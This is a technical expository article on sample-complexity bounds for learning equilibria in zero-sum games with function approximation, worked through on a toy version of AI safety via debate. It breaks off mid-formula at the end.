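# Learning Equilibria of Large Games with Function Approximation

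## Information sets and why counting them fails for language

Learning an equilibrium from play means finding strategies that no opponent can take advantage of, using only experience from playing the same game many times. The subject lies between game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing rewards. Its best-understood results concern games small enough for a computer to store a table with a separate entry for every situation a player can face. A game whose moves are sentences has far too many situations for this, so the learner has to replace the table with a function, such as a linear formula or a neural network, that gives an estimate even for situations it has never met.

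One such game comes from AI safety research. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue over a question in short alternating statements until a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the proposal relies on training that gets close to an equilibrium.

### Games, information sets and equilibria

A game in extensive form is a tree. Play starts at the root, each branch is a move by a player or by chance, and each complete path ends in a payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoff can be a single number that the max-player tries to maximize and the min-player tries to minimize.

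An information set contains all the game histories a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. In a sequential version of matching pennies, the max-player puts a coin under a cup, heads or tails up, and the min-player then names a side. The payoff is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The min-player can't see the coin, so the two possible histories form one information set. If the cup were lifted before the min-player moved, each history would be its own information set, and the min-player would win every time by naming the opposite side.

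A policy assigns a probability to each available action at each of the player's own information sets. It cannot treat two histories in the same set differently, because the player doesn't know which one has occurred. The usual theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they have observed or done. Formally, exactly one sequence of a player's own earlier information sets and actions leads to each of that player's information sets, so these sets form a tree.

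Write $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the expected payoff when the max-player uses policy $\mu$ and the min-player uses $\nu$. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Exploitability measures the distance from that condition by adding up what the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\nu}-\min_{\nu'}V^{\mu,\nu'}.$$

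Suppose that in the covered game the max-player shows heads 70% of the time and the min-player guesses at random. The max-player gets 0.5 whatever it does, so it can't gain by changing its strategy. The min-player could lower the payoff from 0.5 to 0.3 by always guessing tails. Exploitability is therefore 0.2, and it falls to zero when both players randomize evenly.

Markov games are a second family of games, without hidden information. All players see the current state, which together with their joint action determines the distribution of the next state. *The Power of Exploiter* (2021) studies two-player zero-sum Markov games with $H$ steps per episode. It notes that results for trees do not carry over directly, because a Markov game is a graph in which many paths can lead to the same state. With ten states at each of eight steps, a table needs entries for only 80 combinations of state and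 step, while the same game unrolled into a tree can have $10^8$ paths.

A debate in which both sides see every statement fits either description. Its state is the transcript so far, so two different histories never lead to the same state. Treating the debate as a Markov game therefore does not by itself shrink the table.

### From low regret to equilibrium

Most learning algorithms for these games never look for an equilibrium directly. Each player just tries to keep its regret low, where regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. For the max-player, after $T$ episodes with policies $\mu^t$ and $\nu^t$,

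$$R_{\max}=\max_{\mu'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V^{\mu',\nu^t}-V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}\right),$$

and $R_{\min}$ is the mirror image. That two players who each mind only their own regret should end up near an equilibrium looks surprising, but the proof takes a few lines. Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, write it out and call the result folklore.

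Under perfect recall the probability of reaching any point in the tree is a product of three factors: one from chance, one from the max-player's choices along the path and one from the min-player's. If one describes a policy by these products, then $V^{\mu,\nu}$ is linear in $\mu$ when $\nu$ stays put, and linear in $\nu$ when $\mu$ does. So the payoff against the average policy $\bar\nu$ equals the average of the payoffs against $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^T$, and

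$$\max_{\mu'}V^{\mu',\bar\nu}=\frac1T\left(\sum_t V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}+R_{\max}\right),\qquad \min_{\nu'}V^{\bar\mu,\nu'}=\frac1T\left(\sum_t V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}-R_{\min}\right).$$

Subtract the second from the first. The sums cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)=\frac{R_{\max}+R_{\min}}{T}.$$

If both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the exploitability of the average policies goes to zero.

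The average here is of the products, which differs from averaging the probabilities at each information set. Suppose a player goes left with probability 0.9 in one episode and would then always choose action $a$. In the next episode, it goes left with probability 0.1 and would then always choose $b$. A plain average at the second decision gives $a$ probability 0.5. The correct probability is $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$, because most visits to that decision came from the first policy.

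The theorem also does not cover the players' policies at the end of training, which may keep circling the equilibrium while their average converges to it. Under outcome feedback, where the learner sees only the trajectory played and its reward, the exploitability of average policies can shrink like $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds. If the players cannot tell each other what they did, the exploitability of their current policies can shrink no faster than $t^{-1/4}$. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) achieves this rate up to logarithms, in one-shot games and in trees. Leaving constants aside, reaching an exploitability of 0.1 takes 100 rounds at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an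 algorithm whose current policies converge at $t^{-1/2}$ when each learner also observes the opponent's actions. This case is more relevant to debaters, because they read each other's statements.

### What a table costs

Tabular methods store a separate entry for every information set. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved that about $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough for such a method to reach exploitability $\varepsilon$. Here $X$ and $Y$ are the numbers of information sets of the max-player and the min-player, and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions each has at an information set.

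The paper's main algorithm is Balanced Online Mirror Descent. In each episode, the two players follow their current policies. Each player then estimates a loss for every action it took by dividing the observed loss by its own probability of having followed that path, so rarely visited branches count for more when they are visited. A small extra term in the denominator keeps the estimates from becoming too large. The player then shifts probability away from actions with high estimated loss, but only at the information sets it has just visited. The algorithm is "balanced" by weights based on how many information sets lie below each action, which keep large subtrees from being neglected. Computing these weights requires the shape of the tree in advance, but not the payoffs or the chance probabilities.

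With probability at least $1-\delta$, the max-player's regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H^3XAT\,\iota}$, where $\iota=\log(3HXA/\delta)$. Put this and its twin for the min-player into the identity above, and exploitability is of order $\sqrt{H^3(XA+YB)\iota/T}$. Solving for $T$ gives the exact form of the guarantee, now with $\iota=\log(3H(XA+YB)/\delta)$: the average policies have exploitability at most $\varepsilon$ once

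$$T\ \ge\ C\,\frac{H^3(XA+YB)\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some absolute constant $C$. The paper's abstract leaves out the $H^3$. It also leaves out the $H^4$ that a second algorithm, Balanced Counterfactual Regret Minimization, needs.

For any algorithm controlling both players, and any $\varepsilon$ in $(0,1]$, there is a game on which its expected exploitability is at least $\varepsilon$ unless $T\ge c\,(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithms and powers of $H$. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, closed most of the remaining gap and also showed how much worse the bound gets when the tree is not known beforehand.

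| Result | Source | Episodes, up to constants and logarithms | Needs the tree in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD | Kozuno and colleagues | $H^2(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | no |
| Balanced Online Mirror Descent | Bai and colleagues | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | yes |
| Balanced Counterfactual Regret Minimization | Bai and colleagues | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | yes |
| Balanced FTRL | Fiegel and colleagues, 2022 | $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | yes |
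| Adaptive FTRL | Fiegel and colleagues, 2022 | $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | no |
| Lower bound, same number of actions everywhere | Bai and colleagues | $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | – |

If the number of actions can vary between information sets, the lower bound increases by a factor of $H$. Balanced FTRL matches this larger bound up to logarithmic factors, so the question is nearly settled for tabular learning.

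### Counting a debate

We can now apply the formula to a very small debate about one question. Two debaters alternate for eight turns in total, and everything they say is visible. At each turn, the speaker picks one of ten possible arguments. A judge then declares a winner, who receives 1, while the loser receives 0.

The first debater speaks at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. Before those turns there are 1, $10^2$, $10^4$ and $10^6$ possible transcripts, so $X=1{,}010{,}101$. The second debater speaks after 10, $10^3$, $10^5$ or $10^7$ possible transcripts, so $Y=10{,}101{,}010$. With $A=B=10$,

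$$XA+YB=10{,}101{,}010+101{,}010{,}100\approx1.1\times10^8.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula gives about $1.1\times10^{10}$ episodes. Almost all of these come from the last turn, where the count is the number of complete debates, $10^8$. The factor $1/\varepsilon^2=100$ is roughly how many times one has to sample a noisy win-or-lose outcome to estimate its probability to within 0.1, so the total is close to the number of episodes needed to hold every possible debate a hundred times.

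The omitted factors are large. Counting each turn as a step, $H^3=512$ raises the guarantee for Balanced Online Mirror Descent to $5.7\times10^{12}$ episodes, and the logarithm at $\delta=0.05$ multiplies that by about 25. This is probably too pessimistic for a debate, which gives one reward at the end, because the theorem allows a reward at every step. Balanced FTRL needs only a single factor of $H=8$. Even $10^{10}$ episodes, without these factors, would be possible only with an automated judge, since a person judging one debate per second would need about 350 years.

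These debates have only ten arguments per turn. Suppose instead that each turn is 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or piece of a word drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. A single turn then has $50{,}000^{100}\approx10^{470}$ options. Over eight turns, $XA+YB$ is about $10^{3759}$, and reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes about $10^{3761}$ episodes. Treating each token as a separate action doesn't help. The number of actions drops to 50,000, but the number of information sets rises enough to keep the product the same, and the horizon grows from 8 to 800.

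Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counts $3.194\times10^{14}$ information sets in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Even after merging hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits, a standard solver would need 523 terabytes of memory for its table. Researchers could at least imagine hardware that could hold it.

### What the lower bound forbids

The matching lower bound means that for every algorithm, some game of the given size is hard. It doesn't rule out learning to play a language debate near equilibrium. In the unusual game used for the proof, a single player makes $H$ choices in a row, with $A$ options each time, and only the complete sequence affects the reward. This is equivalent to a slot machine with $A^H$ arms, one of which pays slightly more often than the others. No arm carries any information about another, so the learner has to try them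 all. A debate like this would have a judge who slightly favors one exact string of words and treats all other strings the same, however similar they are to it.

What the theorem rules out, then, is an algorithm that handles every game of this size, including those with judges like that.

The toy debate has more structure than the worst case. Each debater makes four choices, so if the judge ignored one side, the other would face $10^4$ arms rather than $10^8$. Because every turn is visible, a learner could also discard many lines of play without exploring them, much as chess programs do. Learning the toy debate may therefore take well under $10^{10}$ samples. Such structure helps very little with natural language. A judge who listens only to the opening statement, and whose preferences follow no pattern, presents a bandit problem with $10^{470}$ arms, to which the lower bound applies with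 $H=1$.

Real games, like real judges, have patterns. In poker, merging hands that differ only by a relabeling of suits cuts the number of information sets by a factor of 23 and loses nothing. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. Since players know their own arrangement, $X$ alone exceeds $10^{33}$, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the tabular formula requires over $10^{35}$ games. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained neural networks on 163 million games of self-play for a few thousand dollars. Their program beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

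This result shows that the number of information sets is a poor predictor of how much play a program needs before it can beat people at a structured game. It does not bound exploitability. The human opponent had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that he knew would not adapt. This is some evidence that the program had no glaring weaknesses, but a best response to it could still do far better than he did.

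### Trading the table for a function

Function approximation lets an algorithm use the assumption that similar situations have related values. The learner fixes a function class, the set of functions it will search, in advance, and each observation then informs its estimates for many situations. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) distinguishes generalizing across contexts, such as different patients, from generalizing across decisions, such as different treatments. A debater needs both, because it will rarely see the same transcript twice and can't try every reply.

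The toy debate shows how much data such an assumption can save. Suppose each argument at each turn has a fixed strength between 0 and 1/8, and the first debater's chance of winning is one half, plus the strengths of its own four arguments, minus the strengths of its opponent's four. This replaces $10^8$ unknown outcomes with $8\times10=80$ unknown numbers. If both sides argue at random, we can estimate each argument's effect from how often the first debater wins when it comes up. To keep total exploitability under 0.1, the choice at each of the eight turns should be within 0.0125 of the best, so each estimate should be accurate to about 0.006. That margin is about three standard errors for an argument that has come up 58,000 times. Every debate tests one of the ten arguments at each turn, so 580,000 debates are enough. The same 80 estimates can also be used to choose arguments after transcripts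 that have never occurred.

The strengths of real arguments don't add up like this. A rebuttal contributes a lot after the claim it answers and nothing anywhere else, so a learner that assigns each argument a fixed strength would continue to misestimate rebuttals no matter how many debates it trained on.

A linear model describes each situation and action by a vector $\phi$ of length $d$, the feature dimension, and takes the value to be $\theta\cdot\phi$ for some unknown $\theta$. A successful bound for such a model would depend on $d$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but not on $X$. *The Power of Exploiter* reserves the term "sample-efficient" for algorithms that need a polynomial number of samples, independent of the number of states, and proves such a bound for linear Markov games: about $H^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to logarithms. With $d=100$, $H=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $6.4\times10^7$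 episodes, whether the game has a thousand states or $10^{3759}$. The bound covers only the number of episodes, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

For classes without a natural dimension the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of the number of functions. Ordinary prediction shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a learner has a finite list $\mathcal F$ of rules that predict the winner from a transcript, and tests all of them on $n$ independent debates. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one given rule's measured error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that any rule on the list is off by that much is then at most $2|\mathcal F|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which drops below $\delta$ once

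$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A network with a million weights of 16 bits each belongs to a class of $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ functions, and the natural logarithm of that size is only $1.1\times10^7$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, that means about $5.5\times10^8$ debates. A table is also a function class, with one free number per entry, so the logarithm of its size, and therefore the number of debates, is again proportional to the number of entries.

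Bai and colleagues name function approximation as a direction for future work, but one cannot simply add it to their theorem. The calculation for prediction assumes that the debates used for testing come from the same source as those the learner will later rely on. In a game, each player changes which transcripts occur as it improves, so a rule that was accurate on earlier debates may be badly wrong on the ones the new policies produce. Foster and Rakhlin show that even with a single learner and no opponent, a class that contains the correct value function is not enough by itself to make reinforcement learning sample-efficient.

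## Realizability and Bellman completeness

A function class satisfies realizability if it contains the function the learner is looking for. In ordinary prediction, realizability and enough data are sufficient for learning. In a game with several steps, the learner works backward from the end and computes each estimate from those for later steps. Most proofs therefore also assume Bellman completeness, which means that one backward step from any function in the class gives a function in the same class or in a helper class.

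### Two Bellman operators

In a zero-sum Markov game, let $f_h(s,a,b)$ be an estimate of the payoff from step $h$ onward when the max-player plays $a$ and the min-player plays $b$ in state $s$. For each state these numbers form a payoff matrix, and the estimated value of the state is the value of that matrix game:

$$V_{f,h}(s)=\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}\ \mu^{\top}f_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)\,\nu ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are probability distributions over actions. The maximizing $\mu$ at each state makes up the policy $\mu_f$ that $f$ induces. The Nash Bellman operator gives the correct estimate for step $h$ on the supposition that the estimate for step $h+1$ is right:

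$$\mathcal T_h f=r_h+\mathbb E\big[V_{f,h+1}(s')\big],$$

where $r_h$ is the reward for playing $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows.

The equilibrium value function $Q^\star$ is the function that equals its own backup at every step.

A second operator belongs to a fixed policy $\mu$ of the max-player. It replaces the value of the matrix game by what $\mu$ earns against the most damaging reply:

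$$V^{\mu}_{f,h}(s)=\min_{\nu}\ \mu_h(s)^{\top}f_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)\,\nu ,\qquad \mathcal T^{\mu}_h f=r_h+\mathbb E\big[V^{\mu}_{f,h+1}(s')\big].$$

The fixed point of this second operator is $Q^{\mu,\dagger}$, the value of $\mu$ against a best response. Suppose the first step of a game gives no reward and always leads to matching pennies. The Nash operator assigns that step a value of 0.5, while the second operator assigns it 0.3 if the max-player's policy $\mu$ shows heads 70% of the time.

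In *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, first presented in 2002, Lagoudakis and Parr (2013) gave what they believed were the first error bounds for approximate values in such games. They used a discount factor $\gamma<1$, under which both operators shrink the largest difference between two estimates by a factor $\gamma$. If $Q$ differs from its own Nash backup by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, then $Q$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $Q^\star$, and the policy it induces loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ against a best response. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.2. Lagoudakis and Parr considered this result more motivational than practical, since nobody can compute $\varepsilon$ over a large state space. The bound also assumes that the class contains a function with small $\varepsilon$ and that the learner can find it.

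### What a game asks of the class

*The Power of Exploiter* gives the learner two classes. The class $\mathcal F$ contains candidate value functions, and the helper class $\mathcal G$ serves only to test them. Realizability with error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}$ means that for every $f\in\mathcal F$ and every step $h$ there are $Q_h,Q'_h\in\mathcal F_h$ with

$$\|Q^\star_h-Q_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}\quad\text{and}\quad\|Q_h^{\mu_f,\dagger}-Q'_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}} .$$

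Completeness with error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}$ means that for every pair $f,f'\in\mathcal F$ and every $h$ there are $Q_h,Q'_h\in\mathcal G_h$ with

$$\|\mathcal T_h f_{h+1}-Q_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}}\quad\text{and}\quad\|\mathcal T_h^{\mu_f} f'_{h+1}-Q'_h\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}} .$$

The exact versions set both errors to zero. Single-agent theory needs only the first inequality on each line. The second is needed here because the learner faces an opponent. To determine how far its current policy is from equilibrium, the learner must estimate that policy's value against a best response, and it draws this estimate from the same function class.

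Suppose the class for the second step of the two-step game contains two payoff matrices, both with 0 off the diagonal. The true matrix has 1 for heads–heads and tails–tails, while the false one has 0.3 for heads–heads and 0.7 for tails–tails. The false matrix induces a policy that shows heads 70% of the time, which earns 0.3 against a best response in the real game. Realizability therefore requires the class for the first step to contain 0.3 as well as the equilibrium value 0.5. Completeness also requires it to contain the false matrix's Nash backup, 0.21, and its backup under the policy that the true matrix induces, 0.15. Two functions thus produce four backups, because each is evaluated under both policies, and $N$ functions can produce $N^2$.

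For a single agent, there is a general recipe for building classes that satisfy both conditions, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes it for evaluating a fixed policy. The recipe starts from a finite list of $m$ models that includes the true one. $\mathcal F$ contains the value function under each model, and $\mathcal G$ contains the backup of each of these functions under each model. $\mathcal G$ then has at most $m^2$ members, so the logarithm of its size, which enters the sample bounds, at most doubles. In a game, the classes can grow much larger, because every value function in the class induces a policy whose value must also be in the class, and this new function may induce yet another policy. A crude count, working backward from the last step, gives up to $m$, $m^2$, $m^4$, $m^8$ functions and so on, so by the eighth step the logarithm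 can be up to 128 times as large as at the first.

When the learner controls only the max-player and faces a real opponent, *The Power of Exploiter* needs only the two inequalities that involve the Nash operator. The guarantee is also weaker. The learner earns nearly the equilibrium value on average, whatever the opponent plays, but its policy may still have large flaws because a weak opponent never exposes them.

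### A larger class can be worse

Suppose two states have true values 1 and 2, written $(1,2)$. Each state leads deterministically and without reward to its own successor, and the successors also have values $(1,2)$. Each player has a single action. Let the function class at both steps consist of all multiples of $(1,2)$. This class contains the true values, so realizability holds exactly. The backup of $c\,(1,2)$ is again $c\,(1,2)$, so Bellman completeness also holds exactly.

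If we add the function $(1,0)$ to the class at the second step, the true values are still in the class, so realizability still holds. But the backup of $(1,0)$ is $(1,0)$, which is not a multiple of $(1,2)$. The nearest multiple, $(1/3,2/3)$, differs from it by $2/3$ in both states, so the completeness error rises from 0 to $2/3$.

Adding $(1,0)$ at the first step as well would restore completeness. The class of all functions, which is the tabular case, is always complete. Completeness can thus hold for a small class, fail for a larger one and hold again for the largest.

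In supervised learning, enlarging the function class may require more data, but it never removes the target function. The usual remedy for a poor fit is therefore a richer class. Jiang and Xie point out that in reinforcement learning this remedy can make a violation of Bellman completeness worse. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers this a drawback of the assumption itself, since one would not expect adding a single function to make learning much harder.

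Enlarging $\mathcal F$ can break completeness, but enlarging only the helper class $\mathcal G$ cannot. A designer could therefore make $\mathcal G$ a much bigger network than $\mathcal F$, where the penalty is a larger $\log|\mathcal G|$. This does not establish how big $\mathcal G$ would have to be, and according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one can rarely verify completeness in advance for a given class and problem.

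### How learning fails without completeness

Keep the class of multiples of $(1,2)$ but change the transitions, so that both states lead to the second state and nothing pays a reward. The true values are now $(0,0)$, which the class contains as the multiple $c=0$. Fitted Q-iteration, the prototype of many practical methods, backs up its current estimate, fits the result by least squares and repeats. From $c\,(1,2)$ the backup is $(2\gamma c,2\gamma c)$. With equal amounts of data from the two states, the new coefficient $c'$ minimizes

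$$(c'-2\gamma c)^2+(2c'-2\gamma c)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c'=1.2\,\gamma c .$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the estimate grows by 8% in every round, moving away from the correct answer even though the class contains it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1996 that the method can diverge in this way, and Jiang and Xie stress that it can do so even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-dimensional class. Without discounting, a small error at the last of 100 steps would grow by a factor of $1.2^{100}$, or about 80 million, by the time it reached the first. The class is the same as before and only the transitions differ, so completeness depends on both the class and the game. One therefore can't certify a network architecture as complete without specifying the game.

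A learner could avoid this iteration by searching directly for a function that agrees with its own backup. But the obvious method, minimizing the squared difference between $f(s)$ and the observed $r+f(s')$, can give the wrong answer when transitions are random. Suppose state $x$ leads with equal probability to $y$, which pays 1, or to $z$, which pays 0. The true values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are 0.5, 1 and 0. At $x$ the observed target is either 1 or 0, so the true function has an average squared error of 0.25 there and no error at the next state. The false values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 have an error of 0.0625 at $x$ and another 0.0625 at the next state. Their total is only 0.125, so the learner will choose them over the true values however much data it has.

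The criterion fails because it includes the variance of the target, which depends on $f$. The standard remedy is to fit the same targets with the best function $g\in\mathcal G$ and count only how much worse $f$ fits than $g$. This works if $\mathcal G$ contains the backup of $f$, which the proofs ensure by assuming completeness. If the backup is missing, the best $g$ also fits badly, and a wrong $f$ can pass the test. The algorithm in *The Power of Exploiter* uses the same test for games, with targets that include the values of matrix games.

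### Linear optimal values are not enough

The failures so far belong to particular methods. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that no method escapes. Their learner acts alone and knows a feature map $\varphi$ for which

$$Q^\star_h(s,a)=\langle\varphi_h(s,a),\theta^\star\rangle$$

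with an unknown vector $\theta^\star$ of length $d$. It also has a simulator, which returns a reward and a next state for any state and action it asks about. Suppose a learner always gets within $9/128$ of the optimum on such problems. For large enough $d$ and $H$, and any $\eta$ with $0<\eta\le\frac12-\frac{2}{\log_2(d-1)}$, its expected number of queries in the worst case is at least of order

$$\min\left\{e^{(d-1)^{2\eta}/8},\ 2^{-H}d^{\,H(1/2-\eta)}\right\}.$$

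The largest permitted $\eta$ turns this into $\min(e^{\Omega(d)},\Omega(2^H))$, which is exponential in the dimension or in the horizon.

In the proof, the learner must find one correct action, $a^\star$, among exponentially many. Each action is assigned its own direction in $d$-dimensional space, which has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. The vector $\theta^\star$ contains the direction of $a^\star$, which is the best choice at every state of a tree where the search has not ended. Taking $a^\star$ gives a reward and ends the search. Any other new action leads one level deeper and gives no reward until the last level, where the learner gets a random win or loss. The probability of winning depends on $a^\star$ so weakly that detecting the dependence takes exponentially many samples. At the first step, every wrong action is worse than $a^\star$ by at least $1/4$.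 The learner must either guess $a^\star$ or infer it from the noisy outcomes at the last level.

A debate has a similar structure. The game is a tree, each move determines the next state, and only the final outcome is random. A debate also has enough actions if each action is a complete statement. But it is too short for the formula to give a large number of queries. With $d=10{,}000$, $H=8$ and $\eta=1/4$, the formula gives only about 270,000, ignoring constants. Weisz and colleagues also analyze a least-squares method that needs about $H^5d^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries to get within $\delta$ of the optimum. For the same $d$ and $H$, with $\delta=0.1$, that is about $3\times10^{42}$. These two results therefore leave a very wide range for the number of queries needed in short games with many features.

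The construction depends on an exponentially small difference between the best and second-best action at the last step. If the best action always wins by a clear margin, a polynomial number of samples is enough with a simulator, but not without one. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that, for some constants $c_0,c_1>0$ and any algorithm that can only play episodes from the start, there is a hard problem with linear $Q^\star$ and a margin of at least $c_0$ at every state. On this problem, the algorithm needs $2^{c_1\min\{d,H\}}$ samples to come within 0.05 of the optimum with probability above 0.1.

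The hard problem, the "leaking complete graph", has one state for each of exponentially many actions, plus a terminal state. An ordinary action $a$ sends the learner to the terminal state at least half the time, and otherwise to state $a$. The learner can learn about the secret action only by taking it or by avoiding the terminal state until the last step, which happens with probability at most about $2^{-H}$. The margin is $1/24$ throughout. With a simulator, the learner could start at the last step, where the rewards reveal the secret action. Without one, it almost never observes those rewards, and the margin and the linear values don't help.

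Simulator access is a strong assumption for a robot or a patient, but a much milder one for a game played in text, because anyone can type up a partial transcript and have the players continue from it. The second lower bound would then not apply to debaters, but the first still would, because it holds even with a simulator. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) later recovered both bounds from a single general measure of difficulty, for $d\ge2^9$ and $H\ge2$.

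### Learning from a fixed data set

Exploration is the obstacle in both constructions. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. The classical condition on such data is concentrability, which requires that no policy visit any state-action pair, at any step, more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and concentrability together are not enough.

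Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For any $S\ge9$, there is a family of problems with at most $S$ states, two actions, a class of two functions and $C\le16$. Every algorithm that uses fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples does badly on at least one problem in the family. This holds even though the function class contains the value function of every policy and the best action's value exceeds the other's by a constant margin. With $10^{470}$ states, the number of possible 100-token statements, the bound exceeds $10^{156}$ samples.

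In their construction the learner makes one decision that matters. The first action is worth $3/8$, up to discounting. The second leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states, among a large number of intermediate states. The learner has to tell two cases apart:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A planted state leads to X, worth 1, with probability | 1/4 | 1/2 |
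| Any other intermediate state leads to Z with probability | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| All remaining transitions lead to | Y, worth 0 | Y, worth 0 |
| Value of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The first action is right in case A and the second in case B. But the data sample all intermediate states evenly, and in both cases $1/8$ of the observed transitions end in X, $1/2$ in Y and $3/8$ in Z. The reward at Z would distinguish the cases, but no policy can reach Z, so the data may omit this reward without violating concentrability. The learner can tell the cases apart only after seeing the same intermediate states repeatedly, which takes a long time in a large state space. The function class doesn't help identify the planted states, because all intermediate states have the same value.

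Random transitions are essential here. If each action determines the next state, the variance problem disappears, and Foster and colleagues note that realizability and concentrability are then sufficient for a single agent. Debates have deterministic transitions, but they fail concentrability. In a deterministic tree, every complete path is followed by some policy, so, as Jiang and Xie observe, $C$ is at least the number of paths. The toy debate with ten arguments per turn has $10^8$ paths.

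Completeness is not enough for efficient offline learning when the data cover only the optimal policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) construct problems with four candidate functions, exact completeness and good coverage of the best policy. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ still takes at least on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\min\{\sqrt{S},1/\Delta^2\}$ samples, where $\Delta$ is the margin of the best action. The learner can narrow down the candidate value functions and still not know which policy is safe to use. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing a policy under the remaining uncertainty. Completeness helps with estimation, but choosing a policy requires something else, such as a large margin or a penalty for straying from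 a reference policy.

### Which of these bounds apply to games

All of these constructions have a single decision-maker. As Lagoudakis and Parr remark, a Markov game in which the opponent has only one action is a single-agent problem. An algorithm that learned an equilibrium in every realizable game would therefore solve the problems above, which no algorithm can.

How much this rules out depends on the version of realizability. In the constructions of Weisz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, the features capture only the optimal values. Their bounds show that a class containing the Nash value function is not enough for a game, but leave open whether a class that also contains the value of every induced policy would be enough without completeness. The offline construction rules out more. Its actions make no difference after the first move, so all policies have the same value function,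 and the class of two functions satisfies the full game version of realizability but not completeness.

### Ways around the lower bounds

Each lower bound leaves room for positive results under extra assumptions:

| Added to realizability of the optimal values | Result | Proved for | Stated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values for all policies, and a simulator | polynomial | single agent | Weisz and colleagues |
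| A constant margin and a simulator | polynomial | single agent | Wang and colleagues |
| A constant margin, and low variance or well-spread features | polynomial without a simulator | single agent | Wang and colleagues |
| Data with "pushforward" coverage | polynomial, offline | single agent | Foster and colleagues |
| Values of induced policies, completeness and low Bellman-eluder dimension | polynomial | zero-sum Markov games | *The Power of Exploiter* |

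"Low variance" means that a policy's losses are not concentrated in a few rare states, and "well-spread" means that the features rarely take extreme values under any policy. Pushforward coverage requires that the probability of any transition to a state be at most $C$ times that state's probability in the data. When transitions are deterministic, every reachable state other than the first must make up at least $1/C$ of the data, so there can be only about $C$ of them. For a debate, this amounts to assuming that there are few enough states to list in a table.

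Suppose the assumption in the first row holds only approximately, so that linear functions of $d$ features represent the value of every policy up to an error $\varepsilon$. A polynomial number of queries is then enough to find a policy within about $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ of the optimum, but finding one within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ can take exponentially many. With 100 features, an algorithm that makes polynomially many queries may lose about ten times the representation error.

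For games, *The Power of Exploiter* proves a similar bound. After polynomially many episodes the max-player's policy is within

$$O\big(\varepsilon+H\sqrt d\,(\varepsilon_{\mathrm{real}}+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{comp}})\big)$$

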